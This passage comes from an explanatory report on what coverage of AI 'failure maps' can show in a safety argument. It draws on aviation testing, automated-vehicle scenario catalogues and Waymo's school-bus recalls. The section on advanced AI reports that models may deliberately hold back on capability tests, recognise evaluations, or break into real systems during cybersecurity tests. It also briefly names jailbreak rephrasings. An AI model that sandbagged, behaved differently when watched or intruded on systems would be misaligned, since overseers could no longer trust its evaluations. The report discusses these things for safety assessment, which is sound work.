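A program's code determines which parts there are to cover. Gay and colleagues show that a developer can change the list of parts by rewriting the code, but anyone with the code and the counting rules can recalculate the coverage figure. A failure map has no such list, because nobody can write down every kind of request a customer might make. So the tester chooses the axes and the number of levels, and a different choice can be equally reasonable.

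The closest substitute is a list that existed before the testing began, such as the company's written policies or the tools its assistant can use. Even this can miss things, since Yadav's airline grid used policy requirements and still missed the cancellation rule. The company could at least have someone outside the testing team set the axes and levels before the search starts. If the team later changed them, it would report coverage on both the old and new grids.

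The duty to explain gaps is easier to borrow. The four explanations for code that didn't run have close counterparts for the company's 4 empty cells:

| Explanation | In aircraft software | On the company's map |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test exercises part of a requirement | The search failed to write such a request, but a person can |
| Missing requirement | The code does something that nobody specified | Nobody has decided how the assistant should respond |
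| Dead code | Nothing can make the code run | No request can combine these properties |
| Deactivated code | The feature is switched off on this aircraft | A filter blocks these requests before they reach the assistant |

Each explanation for an empty cell leads to different work. If the search failed, the company can ask a person to write the requests. If a filter blocks them, the company has to test the filter. The claim that no request can combine two properties will usually be weaker than the claim that code is dead. Engineers can sometimes prove from the code that a line will never run, but for a request the company has only its log of failed attempts. Staff can examine four empty cells individually, but on a grid of 10,000 cells they might have to examine neighbouring cells in groups.

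Quality-diversity search usually generates tests to fill the map's grid. The company could instead follow aviation's order of work by first writing 300 tests from its policies, each with a correct response, and then using the map to see where they fall. If they reached only 60 cells, the other 40 would show where the policies or the tests had gaps. The search would still be useful for finding failures, but it would no longer be the only source of the coverage figure. In aviation, code counts as exercised only if someone has compared the result of running it with the requirement. By the same standard, a visited cell would count only if the company had checked the assistant's answer against its policies.

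The company could take from MC/DC the idea of changing one thing at a time. It could send the assistant the same request twice, once from an ordinary customer and once from someone who claims to be a manager. If the responses differ in severity, claimed authority has its own effect in at least that case. If they hardly ever differ across hundreds of such pairs, the axis may be a waste of cells that another property could use. The test is less clear-cut than for code, because adding a claim of authority also changes the wording, and the assistant's answers vary even to identical requests. The company would need several answers to each version before it could attribute the difference to the claim.

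The experiment by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues also suggests that the company should not rerun only its 96 elites after each update to the assistant, even though they are quick to run and cover the same cells as the whole archive of past tests. In the Java programs, smaller suites with the same coverage missed many of the faults that the complete suites caught. Elites may do better than those smaller suites, since the search chose them for their severity. But that severity was measured on the old version of the assistant, and the test that fails on the new version may be one that the search discarded.

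## Scenario coverage for automated vehicles

Nobody can list every situation a car will meet on the road, any more than the company can list every request its customers might send. At first, developers of automated vehicles mainly reported how far their test cars had driven. Over the past decade, they and their regulators have increasingly asked which kinds of situation the cars can handle. That is close to asking which cells of a failure map a search has visited.

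### The limits of counting miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher, according to the zero-failure bound. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

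That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers and a developer wants to estimate their death rate to within 20%, the fleet has to drive until about 96 people have died, which takes roughly 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

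Fleets have grown since 2016. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, that many cars would drive 275 million miles in five months.

Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation assumes the same system and the same pattern of use throughout. But Waymo released at least two versions of its driverless software within 11 weeks in 2025, so five months of driving would include several versions.

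Some miles also test the car more than others. A thousand miles of empty motorway won't show what the car does when a school bus stops and children get off.

### Scenarios and the operational design domain

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe scenarios at three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car approaches a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing".
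- A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity. The car's speed might be between 15 and 45 miles per hour, and the bus might come into view 20 to 150 metres ahead.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 30 miles per hour and 60 metres. This is the only level that a tester can actually run.

The quantities in a logical scenario can be the axes of a failure map. With ten levels each for speed and distance, the school bus map would have 100 cells, and each test in a cell would be a concrete scenario. Even a full map would cover only one functional scenario, and a catalogue may contain hundreds.

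The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends the car to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It determines which scenarios belong in the catalogue. A developer can therefore raise coverage by removing conditions from the domain.

Waymo did narrow its operations in 2026, though for a different reason. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Limiting operations this way is fairer than deleting hard cells from a map, because the cars stop driving in those conditions, as long as someone notices the weather in time. The company with the 4 empty cells can't do the same unless it blocks the requests that fall in them, since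 customers will send those requests whether or not they are on the map.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. A camera might work as designed and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. Developers can shrink the known unsafe area by improving the car or restricting where it drives. To shrink the unknown unsafe area, they have to find scenarios nobody had considered, and then argue that few enough remain.

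The 6 failing cells on the company's map contained known unsafe requests. The requests the search tried in the 90 quiet cells are known safe, but those cells may also contain unknown unsafe requests.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to evaluate safety with scenarios, concentrating on accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In a presentation on certification, Balcombe (2020) lists sources of foreseeable scenarios, including accident data, risk analysis, developers' experience and variations of key parameters. Limiting the evaluation to foreseeable accidents keeps the task finite but leaves out events that nobody thought of.

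UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety argument but doesn't set a fixed list of tests or a pass mark. Developers must also choose measurements that would show if part of the argument is wrong once the vehicles are in use.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its preamble mentions parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios. It also mentions data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use and criteria for simulation results.

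The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after release, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. They must also explain how their choice of scenarios covers the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" the system will meet, in wording GlobalAutoRegs quotes from a drafting document.

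The rules don't turn this into a coverage target. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing of the fall-back response, which is what the system does when it can't continue driving normally. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the manufacturer should explain why it chose its scenarios and why it ran that many. The Commission's text dropped earlier references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

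This leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE International, an engineering association, proposed letting assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. That would make it harder for a manufacturer to choose both the catalogue and the tests without challenge.

Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may refer to different documents, because the forum considered both a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation in June. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new vehicle types from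 1 July 2027.

### How long it takes to see every type

Anyone who claims to have covered a catalogue of scenarios has to explain why the catalogue is complete. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, de Gelder and colleagues (2024) separate two questions about completeness. The first is whether the collected scenarios cover every relevant aspect of the operational design domain, and the second is whether they capture everything relevant in the driving data they came from.

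De Gelder and colleagues tested their metrics on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from recordings of German motorways. They could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions, and where coverage fell short, they could use the metrics to identify what to add. They left the completeness of the driving data to future research. A car could therefore handle all of these scenarios well without having been tested on situations that the recordings may lack, such as an encounter with a school bus.

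*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer et al., 2019) treats completeness as a coupon-collector problem. In the classic version, each packet contains one random coupon, and a collector wants to know how many packets it takes to complete the set. For driving, each recorded situation corresponds to a packet and each scenario type to a coupon.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely types. The first recording always shows a new type. When *k* types are still missing, the chance that the next recording shows one of them is *k*/100, so the average wait for a new type is 100/*k* recordings. The average total is therefore

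100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 ≈ 519.

The first 96 types take about 310 recordings, and the last 4 take another 208. A developer needs about 750 recordings to be 95% sure of having seen all 100 types.

Real situation types are far from equally likely. If one type made up only one situation in 10,000, it would take 10,000 recordings on average to see it, however quickly the others turned up. If ten of the 100 types were each that rare, it would take about 29,000 recordings on average to see all ten. A type that made up one situation in a million would take a million recordings on average.

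The calculation also needs the number of types and the probability of the rarest, which nobody knows in advance. Without the number of types, a tester can't tell when every type has been seen. The species estimates described earlier can help, but they usually give only a lower limit on how many types are missing. As with grid cells, merging types makes complete coverage easier to reach.

These waiting times apply to discovering a type, not to testing it. Once someone has thought of a stopped school bus, a tester can simulate it thousands of times without waiting for one to appear. This is the main advantage of testing from a catalogue over counting miles.

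### Rare and unlisted events

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and UL 4600's main author, argues that much of the risk may come from events that aren't in any catalogue. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he considers a developer who drives, waits for a failure, fixes it and drives on. This works if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the failures, but if there are many kinds, each extremely rare, each fix removes almost none of the risk.

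Suppose a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average, and one surprise in 1,000 leads to a death. That is one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers. Suppose also that the developer perfectly fixes each kind of surprise the first time a car meets it. The surprises fall into 10,000 equally likely kinds in one version of the example and 100,000 in another.

| Miles driven | Risk left with 10,000 kinds | Risk left with 100,000 kinds |
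|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 90% |
| 275 million | 6% | 76% |
| 1 billion | less than 0.01% | 37% |

The car is equally dangerous at the start in both cases, but it takes about 220 million miles to match human drivers' death rate with 10,000 kinds of surprise and 2.2 billion miles with 100,000. Nobody has shown which case is closer to real roads. Koopman concludes that cars need to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond safely, since developers can't prepare them for every surprise.

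Defenders of catalogues can reply that a catalogue need not stand alone. Data on how often cars meet each type show how much each one matters, and monitoring in use reveals events that the catalogue lacks. Let *e*<sub>c</sub> be the number of times per mile that a car meets type *c*, and *h*<sub>c</sub> the chance that such a meeting ends in a death. Let *e*<sub>u</sub> and *h*<sub>u</sub> be the same quantities for all unlisted events together. The death rate per mile is then

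∑<sub>c</sub> *e*<sub>c</sub> *h*<sub>c</sub> + *e*<sub>u</sub> *h*<sub>u</sub>.

Scenario tests help estimate the first part, and Koopman's objection concerns the second. Suppose staff sort every event from 10 million representative miles into the catalogue, and every event fits. The zero-failure bound then implies that unlisted events occur less than once in 3.3 million miles. If all unlisted events were fatal, they alone could cause up to 27 times as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. To keep deaths from unlisted events below the human rate, at most about one in 28 of those events could be fatal.

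Evidence for that figure would have to come from testing how the car behaves when it fails to interpret its sensor data, so the reply works only if the developer does what Koopman asks for. Staff also have to notice that an event is new, and if they sort events into a fixed list, they may put an unfamiliar one under the nearest heading.

The company could do the same by sorting a sample of real requests by topic, counting those that fit no topic on its list, and testing whether the assistant hands such requests to a human.

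### Failure maps of driving software

Besides mapping failures on digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues mapped the failures of a neural network that steered a simulated car from camera images. Each test was a two-lane road on a clear day, and the car failed if its centre left the lane. The search altered the points that define the road's shape. For each cell of the map, it kept the road on which the car came closest to leaving its lane or, if it left, went furthest out.

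The search ran ten times for ten hours on each of five maps. On the map with the most failing cells, it filled an average of 112 cells, 53 of which contained at least one failure. The grid had up to 25 levels on each axis, so most of its cells may have stayed empty.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated a failure probability for each cell by dividing the number of failing tests by the number of tests the search had generated there. They warn that this estimate can have a large error in cells with few tests, so they added a confidence interval. For *n* tests that all fail, the lower end of the usual 95% interval of this type is

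*n* / (*n* + 3.84).

The researchers highlighted a cell only if more than 80% of its tests failed and the lower limit of the interval for its failure rate was above 65%. With a 95% interval, five failures in five tests give a lower limit of 57%, and eight in eight give 68%. Even a cell in which every test failed would need at least eight tests to qualify.

A few tests without a failure prove little. After five, the upper end of the same interval is still a 43% failure rate. As in other searches of this kind, the tests were also neither independent nor a sample of real use.

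The choice of axes affected what the maps showed. No region had a high probability of failure when the axes were the number of turns and the sharpest turn. A clear high-probability region appeared when the axes were how close the car drove to the edge of the lane and how much its steering varied. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that descriptors of behaviour may be more useful for explaining failures.

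Part of this result may follow from the definition of failure, though. A car that leaves its lane has first driven close to the edge, so one axis nearly measures the failure itself. Nobody knows a road's position on such a map until the car has driven it, and a software update can move the same road to another cell. Yadav's proposed axes for customer-service agents would have the same property. Axes like these can help explain failures, but a developer also needs axes that stay fixed to compare two versions.

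A simulator can also model the car inaccurately. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier comparison in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent results for the same pedestrian-detection system. A cell with no failures in one simulator may therefore have failures in another, and possibly on the road.

To reduce this risk, they tested three lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings. They ran a search in each, then ran each simulator's tests in the other so both failure maps covered the same roads. They merged the two maps and predicted a failure only where both showed one. Finally, they ran the tests in a third simulator, a digital twin built to copy one car.

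The merged map predicted failures in the twin better than either simulator did alone. This supports using more than one simulator, but the twin is also a simulation. The car it copies is a one-sixteenth-scale electric model, and the study gives no failure rate for a full-sized car on a public road.

Whether to require agreement between simulators also depends on the purpose. Suppose each simulator reveals 80% of the real failures, independently of the other. Then 64% of the real failures would appear in both simulators and 96% in at least one. Requiring agreement is reasonable for a developer who wants few false alarms, but one who wants to call a cell quiet should investigate a failure in either simulator, even if some turn out to be false. The benefit of a second simulator would be smaller if both had the same flaw, such as tyres that grip too well.

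Maps for newer systems need additional axes. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety argument for SimLingo, which drives from camera images and follows instructions in ordinary language. The paper divides driving into nine operational scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Where relevant, the argument has to show that the car accepts safe instructions and rejects dangerous ones. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse towards a pedestrian, a hazard that a map of road shapes would not include.

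With only nine scenarios, a developer could soon report 100% coverage, but "vehicle stopping" would include cases as different as a red light and a school bus. The list organises the argument, but the evidence would still have to cover the many situations under each heading.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo noticed the event through its own monitoring. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into similar behaviour after media reports, as it recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

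Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA. Its cars had one set of rules for yielding to school buses and another for not blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. Both had existed for some time when a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

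A catalogue that listed "stopped school bus" would have included this situation, and the cars clearly had rules for it, but the listing could not show that those rules would still work after a change elsewhere in the software. Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests the company ran before the August release. Waymo may have tested stopped school buses on the new version and missed the combinations that failed, which would be a mixed cell with too few tests. Or it may have relied on results from an older version, which would be an out-of-date map.

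Monitoring caught the problem only after cars had begun to pass buses. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from that period. If the first failure had been a collision with a child, monitoring would have detected it too late to prevent it.

Waymo's overall record did not reveal this problem. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That can be true even if the cars mishandle one situation, especially one that makes up a tiny share of all miles. Yadav's agent likewise kept a good average after losing its cancellation tool.

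Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody was hit.

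A simulation in which remote workers always answer correctly would have missed this failure. To cover it, the catalogue would need a descriptor for the worker's answer, with values such as right, wrong and late. The company's map has a similar gap if its assistant refers difficult requests to staff, because the map covers only what the assistant does.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents had occurred after Waymo said its software update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A query is not a finding that the repair failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

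That "most" of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If the weekly rate of incidents had stayed the same, and NHTSA had counted them for the whole period, about 85% would have come after the update. If the true share were 60%, the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and they would also have to allow for school holidays and changes in the size of the fleet.

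The causes of the later incidents matter more than their number, and NHTSA's query is meant to establish them. If the cars were still moving off to make way for the bus, the repair failed. If remote workers were giving wrong answers, the repair may have worked, and the first fault had hidden a second one in the same scenario.

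## Which claims a failure map can carry in a safety argument

When Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025, it had a reason to claim that they would stop for school buses. The incident in Austin two months later exposed a gap in that reasoning, because a software repair doesn't stop a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. Safety engineers use "defeater" to mean a specific reason why evidence might fail to support a claim. A company that wants to rely on a failure map has to look for the defeaters that apply to the map and answer them.

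### How engineers judge a safety argument

Some defeaters show that a claim is false. If the assistant gives a stranger a customer's address, the claim that it never does so is wrong. Other defeaters show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If it turns out that the judge can't recognise addresses, the assistant may still be safe, but thousands of tests without a reported leak are no longer a reason to think so.

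A defeater can have defeaters of its own. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record several levels of them. Suppose staff respond to the doubt about the judge by reading 200 responses, and find that it scored them all correctly. A colleague then points out that all 200 came from failing cells, so the check couldn't reveal leaks the judge missed in quiet cells. The original doubt remains until staff read responses from quiet cells too.

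In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed, the assessor lists the reasons why a claim could be false and tries to refute each one, whereas most safety arguments collect reasons to believe the claim. Reporting 90% confidence after refuting nine reasons out of ten would repeat the mistake of treating coverage as safety, because the remaining reason may be the serious one and nobody knows how many reasons are missing from the list.

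In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the demanding goal of indefeasible confidence, which assessors reach when they can't realistically imagine new information that would change their conclusion. To work toward this goal, they ask whether the claim follows logically from the evidence, how probable it is, whether it survives a deliberate search for defeaters, and what risks remain. If the company released its assistant without testing the 4 unreached cells, it would have to record them as a remaining risk and explain why it accepted that risk.

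Numerical confidence scores have a weakness that also affects failure maps. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *n* observations, the uncertainty is 2/(*n* + 2), the same score as in *CUBICS*.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues give the example of a program that detects traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The uncertainty figure depends only on the sample size, so they add more uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the data. How much to add is a matter of judgement. If the company's judge had marked 5,000 tests as passed, the formula would give an uncertainty of 0.0004, even if the judge could not recognise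 a leaked address.

### Failed searches in arguments about advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI systems often have to base safety arguments on failed attempts to make a model do something dangerous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model can't carry out certain cyberattacks. Nobody can work out a large model's abilities from its design, so the evidence has to come from tests in which evaluators try to make the model perform the attack and fail. Like a quiet cell, a failed attempt may mean that the model can't perform the attack, that the evaluators didn't try hard enough, or that the model held back.

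Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published broader safety arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

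The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its case into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its search for signs of misaligned behaviour in an alignment assessment. The argument from the assessment has the same form as an argument from quiet cells.

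For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic argues separately that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. The distinction makes sense statistically because a small number of random tests will usually miss a rare problem. If a problem shows up in half of all contexts, 20 random tests will miss it about once in a million times, but if it shows up in one context in 10,000, they will miss it 99.8% of the time. Anthropic also lists defeaters of its argument under "limitations", including that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

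In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

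A conclusion holds only as long as the reason for accepting it does. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model needs a new argument, even if Anthropic trains and monitors it in the same way. Similarly, a reviewer might agree that the company's assistant can't cause a large loss through refunds because the payment software rejects anything above $50. That conclusion would be sound, but the map would have contributed nothing to it. If the company raised the cap to $5,000, the map's 96% coverage wouldn't make up for the change.

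A reviewer can also accept one claim in a report and doubt another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that announced only that METR agreed with it would leave out METR's doubt about the threshold.

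A search through records can miss incidents for the same reasons that a search for failures can miss failures. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

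Finding the known incidents again is modest evidence that the wider scan works. By the zero-failure bound, a scan that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and other kinds of incidents may be harder to recognise.

### The company's conclusion, premise by premise

The manager concluded that the assistant is safe because the search covered 96% of the map and the company knows of no remaining failures. Even the weaker conclusion, that the assistant rarely fails badly in use, needs six premises, and each has at least one defeater.

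The map's axes have to fit the failures that matter. A complaint about a leaked address would be a defeater if the customer's request fell in one of the 90 quiet cells, which the map did not mark as failing. To answer it, the company would need to show that past complaints and planted defects usually fall in failing cells. Someone outside the testing team should choose the defects.

The tests in a cell also have to represent the requests nobody tried. Kaur distinguishes between a model that refuses particular wordings and one that reliably avoids the harm behind them. Attackers have got past refusals by rephrasing a request in the past tense, translating it or framing it as role-play. If the assistant passes a test but fails when someone translates the request into Spanish, that failure is a defeater for the whole cell. The company could address this by drawing new requests in each cell and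 testing several versions of each.

Such a check is informative only if the assistant could have failed it. Shihab and Afrin attacked their repaired grading model with wordings they had never used in training, and the exploit rate was at most 1.9%. But the rate for the same wordings had been only 3.7% before the repair, so the low rate afterwards was weak evidence that the repair extended to new wordings.

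The judge has to recognise failures in the responses it checks. The obvious defeater is a response from a quiet cell that the judge marked as harmless but staff can see is a leak. The company could look for one by asking people to read responses from quiet cells, and could measure the judge's miss rate on known leaks. If the judge caught 59 out of 59, its miss rate for leaks of that kind would be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability and could use them to test a search in the same way, but that almost none report how often their search detects the capability.

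The 4 unreached cells have to be harmless, or at least very rare in use. Real requests that fall in them would cast doubt on this, and results from the other 96 cells wouldn't remove that doubt. The company would have to investigate each empty cell, as aircraft engineers do with code that didn't run during testing, or show from a sample of real traffic that customers almost never send such requests.

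The argument assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones. A change like the new returns policy is enough to make this assumption false. The company can replace the assumption with evidence by testing a recent random sample of real requests.

Finally, the company has to release the version it tested. But it ran the search before its engineers repaired the 6 failing cells, and the repair may have changed how the assistant behaves in the others. So the 96% describes a version that the company no longer plans to use. *A Structured Approach* also points out that when a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may change the model without notice. The company would have to freeze the version, search it again, and record which version each result belongs to.

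Replaying old failures is a sensible way to start that new search, because attacks that work on one system often work on another. In Shihab and Afrin's tests, every exploit found on the Qwen grader also worked on the RLHFlow grader, and 93% worked in the other direction. But the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed that a retrained model can resist nearly all the stored attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks found by a new search.

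All six premises have to hold. If the company were 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 30%, because the six 5% doubts can add up. At 99%, it could still be 6%. A false premise wouldn't make the assistant dangerous, but the company would have lost its reason for calling it safe.

### Claims and the evidence they need

Weaker claims need fewer of these premises. The table lists seven claims, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

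| Claim | What the map provides | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | The stored request and the assistant's response | A person to confirm that the response is a failure |
| The company made a stated search | The cells it visited and the worst result in each | The complete log, the budget, the scoring rules and the version tested |
| This version does better than the last under the same search | A map of each version | Equal budgets, several new searches of each version, and a judge that makes the same errors on both |
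| Average severity over the grid is below a stated limit | The list of cells, so that each can get a limit | A justified limit in each cleared cell, and a limit or the maximum score for every other cell |
| The failure rate in use is below a stated limit | Failures to repair first, and a way to group requests | A random sample of real requests and the judge's miss rate |
| The worst case is below a stated limit | Tested points from which to measure distance | A valid Lipschitz constant and covering radius, or a control outside the assistant, such as the refund cap |
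| No failures exist | Nothing, though a single failure would refute the claim | A proof, or a test of every possible input |

Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the next. For instance, a low average failure rate over the grid doesn't guarantee a low failure rate in use, because most customer requests may fall in the worst cells.

The company can make the first two claims today, as long as it says they apply to the version before the repair. It can't claim a limit on the average severity, because its cleared coverage is 0%.

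Companies will often want to say that a new version is better than the old one, but showing this can take more tests than people expect. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of random requests and the new one on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 520 for each, the chance is about 23%. By comparison, 299 tests without a failure are enough to support the claim that a single version's failure rate is at most 1%.

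If the company compares versions using searches instead of random requests, it has to repeat the searches. Suppose it searches each version three times, and all three searches of the new version find fewer failing cells than any search of the old one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six searches come out lowest, so if the versions were equally good, this result would occur by luck one time in 20. With four searches of each version, the equivalent result would occur by luck one time in 70.

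Shihab and Afrin's later repair experiment is a good model for this kind of comparison. They matched the searches before and after the repair and decided what to measure before seeing the results. Average severity fell slightly, and chance was unlikely to explain the drop. The result applies only to the attacks they used, and someone with a different search might find the repaired version worse.

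### Two objections

A developer might object that demands this heavy will make companies give up on failure maps, and that a weak map is better than none. A weak map is better than none for finding failures. The company's search found failures in 6 cells before any customer did and identified 4 cells that need work. Kaur similarly disagrees with critics who consider safety tests nearly worthless, because even 520 independent tests without a harmful answer put an upper bound of about 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers to requests like those in the test.

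In a safety argument, however, a weak map can do harm. If the manager would have delayed the release without a map but goes ahead because of the 96%, the map may leave customers worse off. A map also takes time and money, and the company might learn more about its assistant from 299 random requests than from another month spent trying to fill the last 4 cells. A weak map is worth having as long as the company uses it to support only weak claims.

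If companies keep their coverage results private, outsiders have to rely on the companies' judgement. Other critics might still argue against publishing a coverage figure, because readers will remember "96%" and forget the conditions. This is a good reason not to publish the percentage alone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders need to see as much of the underlying evidence as possible. When Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, only one result came with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how closely the trials were related.

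The METR review also shows that withheld details can matter to readers, since examples missing from the public report worsened the reviewers' view of Anthropic's monitoring. Some details still have to stay private, because a list of working attacks would help attackers, and a developer could train its model to pass published tests without making it safer in general. The company could publish its counts and give the stored tests to an independent reviewer.

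The counts are also less misleading than the percentage. A safety argument can give them in one sentence, such as "The search tested requests in 96 of 100 cells, found failures in 6 and never reached 4." Readers who remember any of it will probably remember that the search missed some cells.

### A defensible claim and the figures to report

With the evidence it has now, the company could write:

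> We ran an automated search for rule-breaking on our assistant before its latest repair. The search used a grid of 100 combinations of how indirectly users put a request and how much authority they claim. It tested requests in 96 combinations and found failures in 6. We have no results for the other 4. Since the repair, the stored requests no longer cause those failures, but we have not searched the repaired version. These results do not set an upper limit on how often the assistant fails in use or how serious its worst failure could be.

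The last sentence may be unwelcome in a press release, but it prevents the misreading that the manager fell into. If the company later tested the repaired version on a random sample, it could add a stronger claim:

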